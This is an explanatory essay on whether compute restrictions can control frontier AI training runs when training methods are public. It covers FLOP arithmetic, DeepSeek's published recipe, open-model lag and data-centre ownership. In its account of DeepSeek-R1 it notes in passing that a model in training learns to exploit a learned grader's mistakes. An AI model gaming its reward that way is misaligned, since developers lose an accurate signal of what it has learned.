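# Can restricting access to compute control large AI training runs when the recipe is public?

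## What does a large training run need, and what would it mean to control one?

A large AI model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A long computation, the training run, sets these parameters by passing a very large amount of text and other data through the model and correcting them a little at a time. A run near the scale of the leading models of its day takes skilled people, data and a great deal of computing power, or compute. Governments have begun to restrict compute. The United States limits exports of the most powerful AI chips, and since November 2026 it has also limited Chinese companies' rental of such chips in certain overseas data centres. Researchers disagree about how much these restrictions can achieve, because much of the recipe for training (model designs, data preparation,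 methods, engineering practice) is public and anyone may copy it.

Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the most common form of training, the model starts with a forward pass, in which it receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program measures the error by comparing this prediction with the token that actually followed. In the backward pass, it works back through the model to find how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. The program then shifts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error and repeats the cycle with the next batch of text until the data or the budget runs out.

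Developers divide training into pretraining, the long first stage on broad data, and post-training, the later stages that shape how the model performs particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution links limits on remote computing mainly to pretraining, because the large pretraining runs behind flagship models need so much computing, according to Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, a Voice of America report of December 2026 ("SI" is super intelligence, the US government's recent term for AI). Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) also wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that post-training typically needs far less compute. This is somewhat less true now that reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success, has grown, and counting only pretraining compute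 can miss a good part of the total.

This work is done on AI chips, mostly descendants of graphics processors, which carry out many multiplications at once. Computing capacity is often counted in H100s, a 2022 chip from Nvidia. A developer joins thousands of such chips into a cluster with fast network links, which matter nearly as much as the chips. A model of 100 billion parameters does not fit into the memory of a single H100, so several chips must each hold a part of it. Each correction of the parameters also starts from the result of the previous one, so the developer cannot split the job into pieces, run them separately for three months and combine the results at the end. The chips usually exchange results at every step, many thousands of times in a run, and a slow link or a broken chip can hold up the rest.

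### How much computing a run takes

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as one multiplication or one addition. A simple rule gives a good estimate of the FLOP in a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains the factor of six. For each token, the forward pass uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, which adds four. *Truncate or Not?* (October 2026) still uses these counts. The rule counts only active parameters because in many current models each token passes through only a fraction of the total.

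*Don't be lazy* (2025) lists what the rule leaves out, mainly attention, which relates the tokens in a passage to one another, and embedding, which turns tokens into numbers. Attention made up less than a tenth of total compute for most of the models in the GPT-3 paper, though its share grows with the length of the passages a model reads. An error of that size matters little for judging whether a customer is training a model near the frontier.

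Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, FLOP under the rule. If an H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second at its peak, and the developer gets 40% of this in practice because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run then takes 1.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 4.2 million chip-hours. That is about 475 years on a single H100, or about 87 days on a cluster of 2,000 running day and night.

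This conversion lets an outsider estimate the bill for training a model, or work back from a bill to a model, since companies that rent out chips charge by the hour. It also helps in estimating how much power a run needs. Sastry and colleagues put an eight-chip H100 system at 10.2 kilowatts, so the 2,000 chips in the example would draw about 2.5 megawatts before cooling, and a cluster of 20,000 would draw more than 25 megawatts. The training runs for the leading models of 2026 are much larger than the example.

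Developers can train models of different quality with the same amount of compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that DeepMind's model Gopher was too large for its compute budget, and that the same compute would have produced a better model with a quarter of the parameters and four times as many training tokens. DeepMind built that model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher. By the rule, training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the example above. A limit on compute therefore limits only the product of parameters and tokens, and how good a model a developer gets from that product depends on the recipe.

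### The compute claim and the know-how claim

One position, here called the compute claim, is that whoever controls access to the chips can control the training run. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, make the fullest case for it, based on four properties of compute.

Compute is detectable because a large run occupies thousands of chips in a building that needs permits, cooling and megawatts of power. It is excludable because the owner of a chip can cut a user off, and while one customer is using the chip nobody else can. Readers of a published paper, by contrast, can each copy it for almost nothing and leave the original where it was. Compute is quantifiable because one can count chips and multiply by their speed and hours of use. Its supply also has chokepoints, which are stages with very few suppliers. In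 2024 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market in data-centre graphics processors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the rental of computing power outside China.

All four properties would be of no use if a developer could reach the frontier with a handful of chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, therefore begins nearly the same list with another premise, that compute is necessary.

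*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) extends the argument from selling chips to renting them out. Once a government lets a chip leave the country, it cannot recall it or control how it is used. A cloud provider, meaning a company that rents out computing power in its own data centres, keeps the chip, knows how many hours each customer has used, and can end the service at any moment. In its strongest form, the argument for controlling compute is that a developer who has read everything published on training still cannot produce a model until someone supplies millions of chip-hours, and that the few firms able to do so know what they have sold and to whom, and can stop supplying it.

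Proponents of compute controls acknowledge their limits. Egan and Heim grant that their scheme would miss dangerous models that need little compute. Sastry and colleagues point out that a government may find a data centre and still not know what its chips are computing, and that an owner might put a data centre underground. Control is also harder because the same chips are used to train models and to run them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) contrasted this with nuclear power, where a country can run a reactor on imported fuel without either of the two processes that only a bomb requires. A ban on training that still allowed ordinary use would need a way to tell the two apart inside the data centre.

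The know-how claim is that many actors will train large models with whatever chips they can get, because the methods spread through papers, code and people who change jobs, and no authority can recall them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made a version of this argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They argue that limits on the spread of nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI, they say, has no such physical bottleneck, its core techniques are well known, and rival states can match frontier capabilities within months. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) accept that chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. But they think the similarity is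 weak, because smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced chips to China, the current suppliers' lead is temporary, and copying technical knowledge doesn't use it up.

Others add that better methods reduce the number of chips needed. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes an "access effect" in which, as methods improve, a given model takes less compute to reproduce and more actors can reproduce it. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, warned that existing governance rests on a "Big Compute" picture of AI, which smaller and less detectable models may overturn. In the model presented in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), returns to scale diminish, so the advantage of the largest models over modest ones shrinks over time. If all this is right, the controls could fail even if the chokepoint holds, because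 the number of chips that matters could fall to what an ordinary buyer can find.

I doubt that "no physical bottleneck" can stand as written. Chips are physical, and the arithmetic above calls for a lot of them.

The know-how claim requires only that the bottleneck be leaky or short-lived. Kapoor and Narayanan also point to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, and to paid access to the best models, and conclude that the public is at most a few months behind the frontier. But people can use these models without having trained them, so this is strong evidence that capabilities can't be kept out of circulation, and weaker evidence that a chip supplier can't stop a training run.

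*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Dean Ball, says both that there is no frontier AI without frontier compute and that goods people want will slip past government controls on their movement. These two claims can both be true. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) rejects the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint, but still recommends compute thresholds, amounts of compute above which a restriction applies, as one layer of policy among several. The disagreement is over how many chips a good recipe can save, how many a determined buyer can get by other routes, and how soon.

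### What "control" could mean, and over whom

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "control" to mean different things. A government might want only to learn, before or during a run, who is training a model and roughly how large it is. It might want to allow the run only if the developer meets certain conditions, such as securing its systems against theft or testing the model for dangerous abilities. Or it might want to prevent the run altogether, or settle for delaying it.

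Egan and Heim's proposal covers three of these. Under a know-your-customer (KYC) duty borrowed from banking, a cloud provider would verify who a large customer is and who owns it, and report high-risk cases to the government. The same check could confirm that the customer follows safety rules, and the provider could turn away customers on a government list. Conditions depend on notice and on a credible threat to withhold the chips. Delay requires neither, because an export ban can slow a laboratory by leaving it with fewer or worse chips, even if no official has ever identified it.

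Having fewer chips delays a training run. The example run would take about six months with 1,000 chips instead of 2,000, and nearly a year with 500, by which time competitors may have moved on. Feng cites a person familiar with the operations of Moonshot, a Chinese developer, who said that its major releases, now roughly six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all access to overseas computing power. That is one unnamed source speaking within weeks of the new American rule, but Horowitz and Kahn expect export controls in general to have this sort of effect, creating a window of time before others catch up. Preventing a run is much harder than delaying it, because it requires closing every route to enough chips, whether by rental, purchase, smuggling or domestic manufacture, and keeping them all closed while the number of chips required falls.

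Control also depends on who is doing the training. A small company usually rents, and if the few providers with large clusters refuse it, it may have no other source of compute. A foreign laboratory may also rent abroad, but it can use domestic or smuggled chips too, and the government that wants to restrain it has no direct authority over it. A leading developer often owns its chips or has a close partnership with the cloud company that does, so a rule addressed to providers can amount to asking a firm to report on itself or its business partner. Egan and Heim suggest for this reason that the duty might extend to companies that use their own compute. A state can build its own data centres, hide them, and exempt them from its own laws.

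The answer may differ for each of the sixteen pairings of four kinds of control with four kinds of actor. For example, a provider can notice a small company's large run on rented chips by doing little more than adding up its own invoices. Preventing a state with its own chip factories from training a model would require control of those factories.

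## How much of the recipe is public, and is it enough to train a frontier model?

Outsiders can find a published version of nearly every part of the recipe for training a large model, though seldom the version that the strongest developers use. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, has given one of the fullest accounts of a model that was near the frontier at the time. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how it built a general language model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how it then trained that model to reason step by step. DeepSeek also released the parameters of both models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less about their main models.

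When a developer releases a model's parameters, outsiders can read its architecture from the files, but the files don't contain the training data or the steps that produced the parameters. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese test of how well models use tools, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 among current open-weight models. A few non-profit, academic and company teams go further and release everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, published the data, code, intermediate versions and training logs for its Olmo 3 models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

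### The parts of the recipe

Architecture is the easiest part of the recipe for outsiders to copy. DeepSeek-V3 is a transformer, the design that nearly all language models share, with a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks eight of them for each token. These layers also have one expert that every token uses. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, which saves compute. DeepSeek gives the number of layers, their widths and the equations. It also explains how it avoided a common problem with this design, that routers tend to overload a few experts. The usual remedy is to penalise imbalance during training, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small number to each expert's score. It lowers that number after a training step in which the expert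 received too many tokens and raises it after one in which the expert received too few.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose even the sizes of their main models. In June 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, listed 33 of the largest known models. It could estimate the training compute of only nine with high precision, none of which came from those three companies.

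Scaling laws, such as the Chinchilla result on dividing compute between parameters and tokens, are public too, but a developer can't simply read the right ratio for a new model off them. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, had 22 counting all its parameters and 400 counting only the active ones. Developers can't tell which figure to compare with Chinchilla's from a law fitted to models without experts, so they train many small models and extrapolate. Ettinger and colleagues report that small models score at chance level on some tests, so a small trial may not show which of two datasets is better. They grouped similar tests, devised substitute measures that can show differences between small models, and enlarged or dropped the noisiest tests. The leading developers mostly don't publish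 the results of their own trials, which are much larger.

Much less is public about data. DeepSeek reports that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and that it raised the share of mathematics and code, included more languages and reduced repetition. It doesn't list the sources or their proportions, so nobody could rebuild the dataset from the report. Olmo's makers released their pretraining mix of roughly 6 trillion tokens, the 9-trillion-token pool they drew it from, and their tools for removing duplicates. An outsider can therefore start from a good dataset without knowing what is in OpenAI's or DeepSeek's.

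Pretraining settings include the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the parameters. DeepSeek published its full schedule. The rate rose to 2.2 × 10^-4 over the first 2,000 steps, stayed there until the model had read 10 trillion tokens, and then fell in stages to 7.3 × 10^-6. The amount of text used for each correction grew fivefold early in the run. Too high a rate can ruin a run and too low a rate wastes it, so these numbers save anyone copying the recipe many trials.

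Until 2025, reinforcement learning for reasoning was probably the best-kept secret in the recipe. In September 2024 OpenAI showed with its model o1 that a model could solve harder problems if training taught it to work at length before answering, but it gave only a broad description of the method. DeepSeek published one four months later. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, in mathematics for example, and writes 16 attempts. A program rewards each attempt for a correct answer and for the right format. The training program then compares the attempts with one another:

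advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in other attempts less likely. Suppose four of 16 attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

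DeepSeek also describes pitfalls that other developers would otherwise have to discover through their own experiments. It did not use a second neural network to grade the reasoning, because a model under training learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. It did need such graders to judge helpfulness in the last stage of R1's training, but used them for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps. It also found that the setting that limits how far one update can shift the model hurts performance when too low and can make training unstable when too high. DeepSeek again discloses less about its data. For the roughly 800,000 worked examples used in another stage, the report gives only totals by subject and a few samples.

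Cluster engineering is probably the hardest part to learn from published papers. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. To work around the slower links, its engineers had chips compute while data was in transit and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data. They also did much of the arithmetic with eight-bit numbers instead of the usual sixteen-bit ones. They never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model. But their cluster had only 2,048 chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, and DeepSeek's account contains no evidence about what breaks in a cluster that large.

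### What the $5.6 million pays for

By the rule of six, training DeepSeek-V3 took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24, FLOP. DeepSeek reports 2.788 million H800 chip-hours for the full training, or a little under two months on its 2,048 chips. Pretraining accounted for 2.664 million of those hours, which is consistent with the FLOP estimate. Together they imply about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, or 35% of the H800's peak at sixteen-bit precision. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on this chip. DeepSeek's 35% is at the top of that range, which is plausible for a team that used eight-bit arithmetic and tuned its software closely to the hardware.

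The much-quoted cost of about $5.6 million is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It excludes salaries and payments for data. DeepSeek states that it also excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, methods and data. The figure does not seem to cover the reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training either, since that stage accounts for only 5,000 of the chip-hours. Comparing the $5.6 million with an American laboratory's annual budget therefore compares one training run with a whole research programme.

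Ettinger and colleagues add a similar caution to their own figure. The first reasoning version of their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That time includes crashes, restarts and repeated attempts at post-training, but not the research that produced the recipe. The model's pretraining took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of six, a third of DeepSeek-V3's.

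### Does publication suffice?

One test of a published method is whether other people can get it to work. The Allen Institute's previous 32-billion-parameter model, Olmo 2, dates from March 2025 and was not built to reason at length. It scored 4.6% on AIME 2024 in the institute's own tests. Olmo 3.1 Think, a model of the same size from December 2025, scored 80.6%. Its training included reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, as in DeepSeek's report of January 2025. The comparison overstates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the team also trained on worked reasoning generated by other models. But a non-profit with about a thousand chips had a working version of the method within a year of its publication. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully open model, with data mixtures and code released, that was trained on AMD's chips instead of Nvidia's.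 Its last training stage was also reinforcement learning, though the model has only 2.8 billion active parameters.

When the inventor does not publish, reproduction takes longer, but perhaps not much longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a test of writing code for unusual machine-learning problems. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on that test, and Meta's Llama 3 405B was the first to do so. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI previewed o1, although R1 did not catch up completely. DeepSeek had no recipe from OpenAI, but it knew that such a model was possible and that reinforcement learning was involved.

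Meta used a training run of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to match GPT-4, whereas DeepSeek needed a new way of training a base model it had already built to follow o1. We would expect this difference if the compute claim were true, though two cases can't establish a pattern.

Many organisations have trained models at the larger scale. Epoch AI's list of June 2025 has 33 models from twelve developers, including Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Each model took an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more to train, roughly the scale of GPT-4, which was the first on the list, in March 2023. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models also reached that threshold. Some of the estimates are loose because Epoch inferred the compute from test scores when a developer disclosed too little, and that method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

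The list is better evidence that the recipe works at GPT-4's scale than that it works at the frontier, where training runs had become much larger by then. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 20 times as much as GPT-4. Neither Aramco nor the American start-up Inflection, which reached 10^25 FLOP in 2023, is among the leading developers of 2026. DeepSeek-V3 used only a third of the threshold compute, so it is not on the list, yet it scores 133 on Epoch's index of general capability, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. Counting large runs therefore misses some of the followers that used the public recipe best.

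### How far open models trail, and why

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the strongest open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This test is lenient, since an open model counts as level if it wins in as few as 5% of resampled comparisons. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the gap grew to six months. Epoch AI had earlier found an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

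A different index gives a similar result. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by June GLM-5.2 had reached the level GPT-5.4 was at 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 9 points higher. These lags measure how long ago a closed model was at the best open model's current level, and the open model may need longer than that to reach today's frontier.

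The true gap may also be wider. Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more for public tests. They also note that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, on which open models trail by about seven months.

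In *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai reports that it first released the model under a false name, and that a quarter of the users who guessed its origin thought it was one of Anthropic's Claude models. Z.ai concludes that the gap to the best proprietary models is narrowing, "but the race is far from over". Epoch's index shows a clearer gap than the users' guesses do. GLM-5 scores 147, against 155 for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month.

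The four-month lag of open models gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on how long the recipe takes to spread, because other factors also affect it. The laboratories behind the open models have had less compute. Epoch puts the training of Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's model of January 2026, at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and that of GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25, though the second figure is speculative. With as many chips, Moonshot might have trailed by less, or not at all. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, can narrow the gap in test scores even if the follower has not learned how the original developer trained its model. The lag also depends on who chooses to release weights, and a company with excellent know-how may decide not to.

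### What the published recipe lacks

Leading developers have unpublished efficiency gains. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute in the final training run of GPT-5 than in that of GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the better model. Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, since OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If this is right, experiments with unpublished results helped OpenAI train a better model with a smaller final run.

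A comparison between well-funded developers points the same way, but more weakly. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 after training it with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later after using about an eighth as much. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch's index and Grok 4 scores 147. Both compute estimates are speculative, and the error ranges of the scores overlap. But even a tie would be hard to explain if everything that matters were in the public literature, because xAI's engineers could read it too.

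Meta had the chips too, and had already trained Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch's June 2025 list has a much larger successor, Llama 4 Behemoth, still in training. Meta came close to the leaders only with Muse Spark, a closed model from April 2026, which scores 155. Meta's case shows that chips and a published recipe don't guarantee that a company will keep up with the leaders. It is poor evidence about any particular secret, because a company can fall behind for many reasons, including bad management and lost staff.

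Some of the missing knowledge may be tacit, meaning skill that comes from doing the work and that written instructions don't convey. A report can list the settings that worked for one model, but an engineer who has watched many runs also knows which small irregularities in the error curve are harmless and which are reason to stop a run on 2,000 chips. Nobody has measured this well, and the evidence is indirect. DeepSeek had already tested V3's two main architectural ideas in its earlier model V2. The Olmo team ran each stage of post-training several times with different learning rates and other settings, even though it had access to the published research and had released a complete set of models the year before.

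Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is the largest finished run on Epoch's list for which the developer disclosed both parameters and tokens. Grok-3 used about 12 times as much compute. The public recipe is therefore good enough to train a model that would have led the field a year or two ago, and skilled developers can use it to train one that trails the leaders by months. It is unknown whether a newcomer could use it to complete a run at the scale of the current leaders, because no outsider has publicly tried.

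### How much experimenting a follower can skip

A frontier developer uses most of its research compute to find out what works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs, basic research, synthetic data and unreleased models. These figures are rough because they rely on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection, and because Epoch had to guess how many years OpenAI spreads its research costs over.

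Denain and Wu made the same calculation for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

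A company that follows others and can read what worked for them should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should make up a larger share of its spending. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai barely does. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose cost is very uncertain. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which is true if one looks only at these shares.

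In absolute terms, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on everything other than final runs, while Z.ai spent about $190 million and MiniMax about $110 million. Part of the difference is that smaller models need smaller trials. Even so, Z.ai spent about a twenty-fourth as much as OpenAI on experiments, and its models are only months behind the frontier. It is hard to see how it could have done this without other people's results, whether from papers, rumour or studying their models.

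If DeepSeek-V3's final run had made up 9.6% of the compute behind the model, as at OpenAI, the whole programme would have taken about 29 million chip-hours, or more than a year and a half on its cluster of 2,048 chips. A follower with the recipe could repeat the final run on the same cluster in about two months, plus the time for whatever trials it needed to get its own software and data working.

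Publication therefore weakens some compute restrictions more than others. A rule that leaves a laboratory short of chips forces it to choose between experiments and final training runs, but the laboratory loses less by cutting its experiments if it can read about other people's. Publication weakens a rule against the final run less, because a follower still needs the chip-hours, even if better methods reduce the number each year. Published research also saves a follower less compute as it catches up. To overtake the leaders, it would have to discover things nobody has published, which would require compute on roughly their scale.

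## How much compute does a frontier run take, and who owns it?

As of July 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run. Epoch estimates that the run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 150 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. There appears to be no higher public estimate for any 2026 model, though developers may well have used more compute without disclosing it. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a successor to Grok 4 would have taken 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026.

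If an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 350 million chip-hours. That would take a cluster of 100,000 H100s nearly five months and cost about $700 million at $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is lower, at 246 million chip-hours and $490 million. To complete 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million chip-hours, each chip would have had to average 5.6 × 10^14 operations a second, or 57% of its sixteen-bit peak. That is high for so large a cluster, though xAI could have reached it by doing part of the arithmetic with eight-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did. Epoch had to work from vague public statements by xAI, so a difference of this size is not surprising.

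Epoch estimated the run's cost at $490 million both from rental prices and from the depreciation and electricity costs of a developer that owns its chips. On these assumptions, owning the chips doesn't make a run much cheaper. Electricity use came to about 310 gigawatt-hours, or an average of about 130 megawatts for a cluster of 100,000 chips, including cooling.

Estimates for some other developers are less precise. Epoch AI based its estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on little more than comments suggesting that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It concluded that the run took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

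A developer with enough chips for a much larger run may still decide against one. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, would take at least 200,000 chips and probably more. OpenAI then had about 500,000, and it needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. The run would have used about half of its chips for three months, which Josh You called "pretty irresponsible". By the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, about 320,000 of them, less than a fifth, could complete the same run in three months, so this reason for not doing one has weakened.

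More developers are reaching the scale that only xAI had reached in early 2025. Its Grok-3, released that February, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training. If trends continue, there will be about 30 models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

### The largest data centres

In September 2024, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis held the record for computing power at a single AI site, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents, meaning its chips had the combined peak performance of about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI found that the record has since doubled about every seven months, and projected that xAI's next site, Colossus 2, would pass a million H100-equivalents in July 2026.

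Three sites lead Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which dates from November. New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 has about 946, and the Abilene site in Texas, where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle, has about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch infers many of these numbers from cooling equipment visible in satellite images and expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so any of the three could be the largest.

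With 1.1 million H100-equivalents, Colossus 2 could in principle repeat a run of Grok 4's size in just under two weeks. The run would need all the site's chips, linked together and doing no other work, which is unrealistic because Epoch lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of the site alongside xAI. But a run that took months in 2025 need not take months now, which leaves less time to notice one while it is under way.

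### Owners and tenants

According to the compute claim, developers mostly rent this capacity, and from only a few companies. The second part is roughly right. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's share is TPUs, chips it designs itself. These figures are a better guide than general cloud market shares, which also count revenue from storing files and hosting websites.

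Owning chips is different from renting them out, though. Meta buys its chips mainly for itself, and Google divides its own between its laboratory, its other products and outside customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much capacity five leading American developers use, whoever owns it. (xAI now belongs to SpaceX and goes by the name SpaceXAI.)

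| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | mostly rented, from Microsoft, Oracle and others |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | mostly rented, from Amazon, Google and others |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | its parent company's |
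| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | its own |

OpenAI and Anthropic account for 48% of the computing power at these five companies. A rule on rental would therefore cover about half of that power, but not the company behind the largest known run.

Epoch AI estimates the world's AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025 at roughly 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only 20% to 30%. The 100,000 H100s that could train Grok 4 in five months are less than 1% of the total. Most of the other chips are already in use, and many are in clusters too small for such a run. But compute is scarce in the sense that chips are expensive and other customers have already booked them, not in the sense that only a handful of clusters in the world would be large enough.

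When OpenAI or Anthropic signs a deal for a data centre, it usually buys reserved chip capacity, network bandwidth and storage, not the building, according to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026). OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The full terms of these data-centre contracts, including the grounds on which a provider may suspend service, are mostly secret. Unlike a customer who rents a few chips by the hour, a tenant of this size may fill most of a site for years, so the provider knows who it is and has probably ordered chips and borrowed money relying on its payments.

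Some developers instead buy chips and place them in another company's building, an arrangement called colocation. The landlord can cut the power, but it doesn't run the machines and has no billing records showing how many chip-hours they use.

Newer companies such as CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and Fluidstack specialise in renting out AI chips. They depend on raising money, because a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reported by The Information. CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026, more than the record eighteen months earlier. Fluidstack's Lake Mariner site serves Anthropic and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates.

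CoreWeave is also building a site for Microsoft, which itself rents out computing. A developer's provider can therefore be a customer of the company that owns the chips. If a rule requires only the owner to identify its customer, the owner can truthfully answer "Microsoft" without knowing who is training what. The rule has to require each company in the chain to identify its customer, or place that duty on the company that deals with the developer.

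Nobody outside the industry has a full list of owners. Epoch AI tracks the large cloud companies, leading developers and Chinese customers, but attributes "a significant minority" of the world's AI chips to other owners. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* surveys individual sites and covers an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Epoch's table lists no owner or user for the DayOne campus at Nusajaya in Malaysia, which had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. A government could use its legal powers to find out more than Epoch can, at least about companies on its own territory.

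### Providers that invest in their customers, or compete with them

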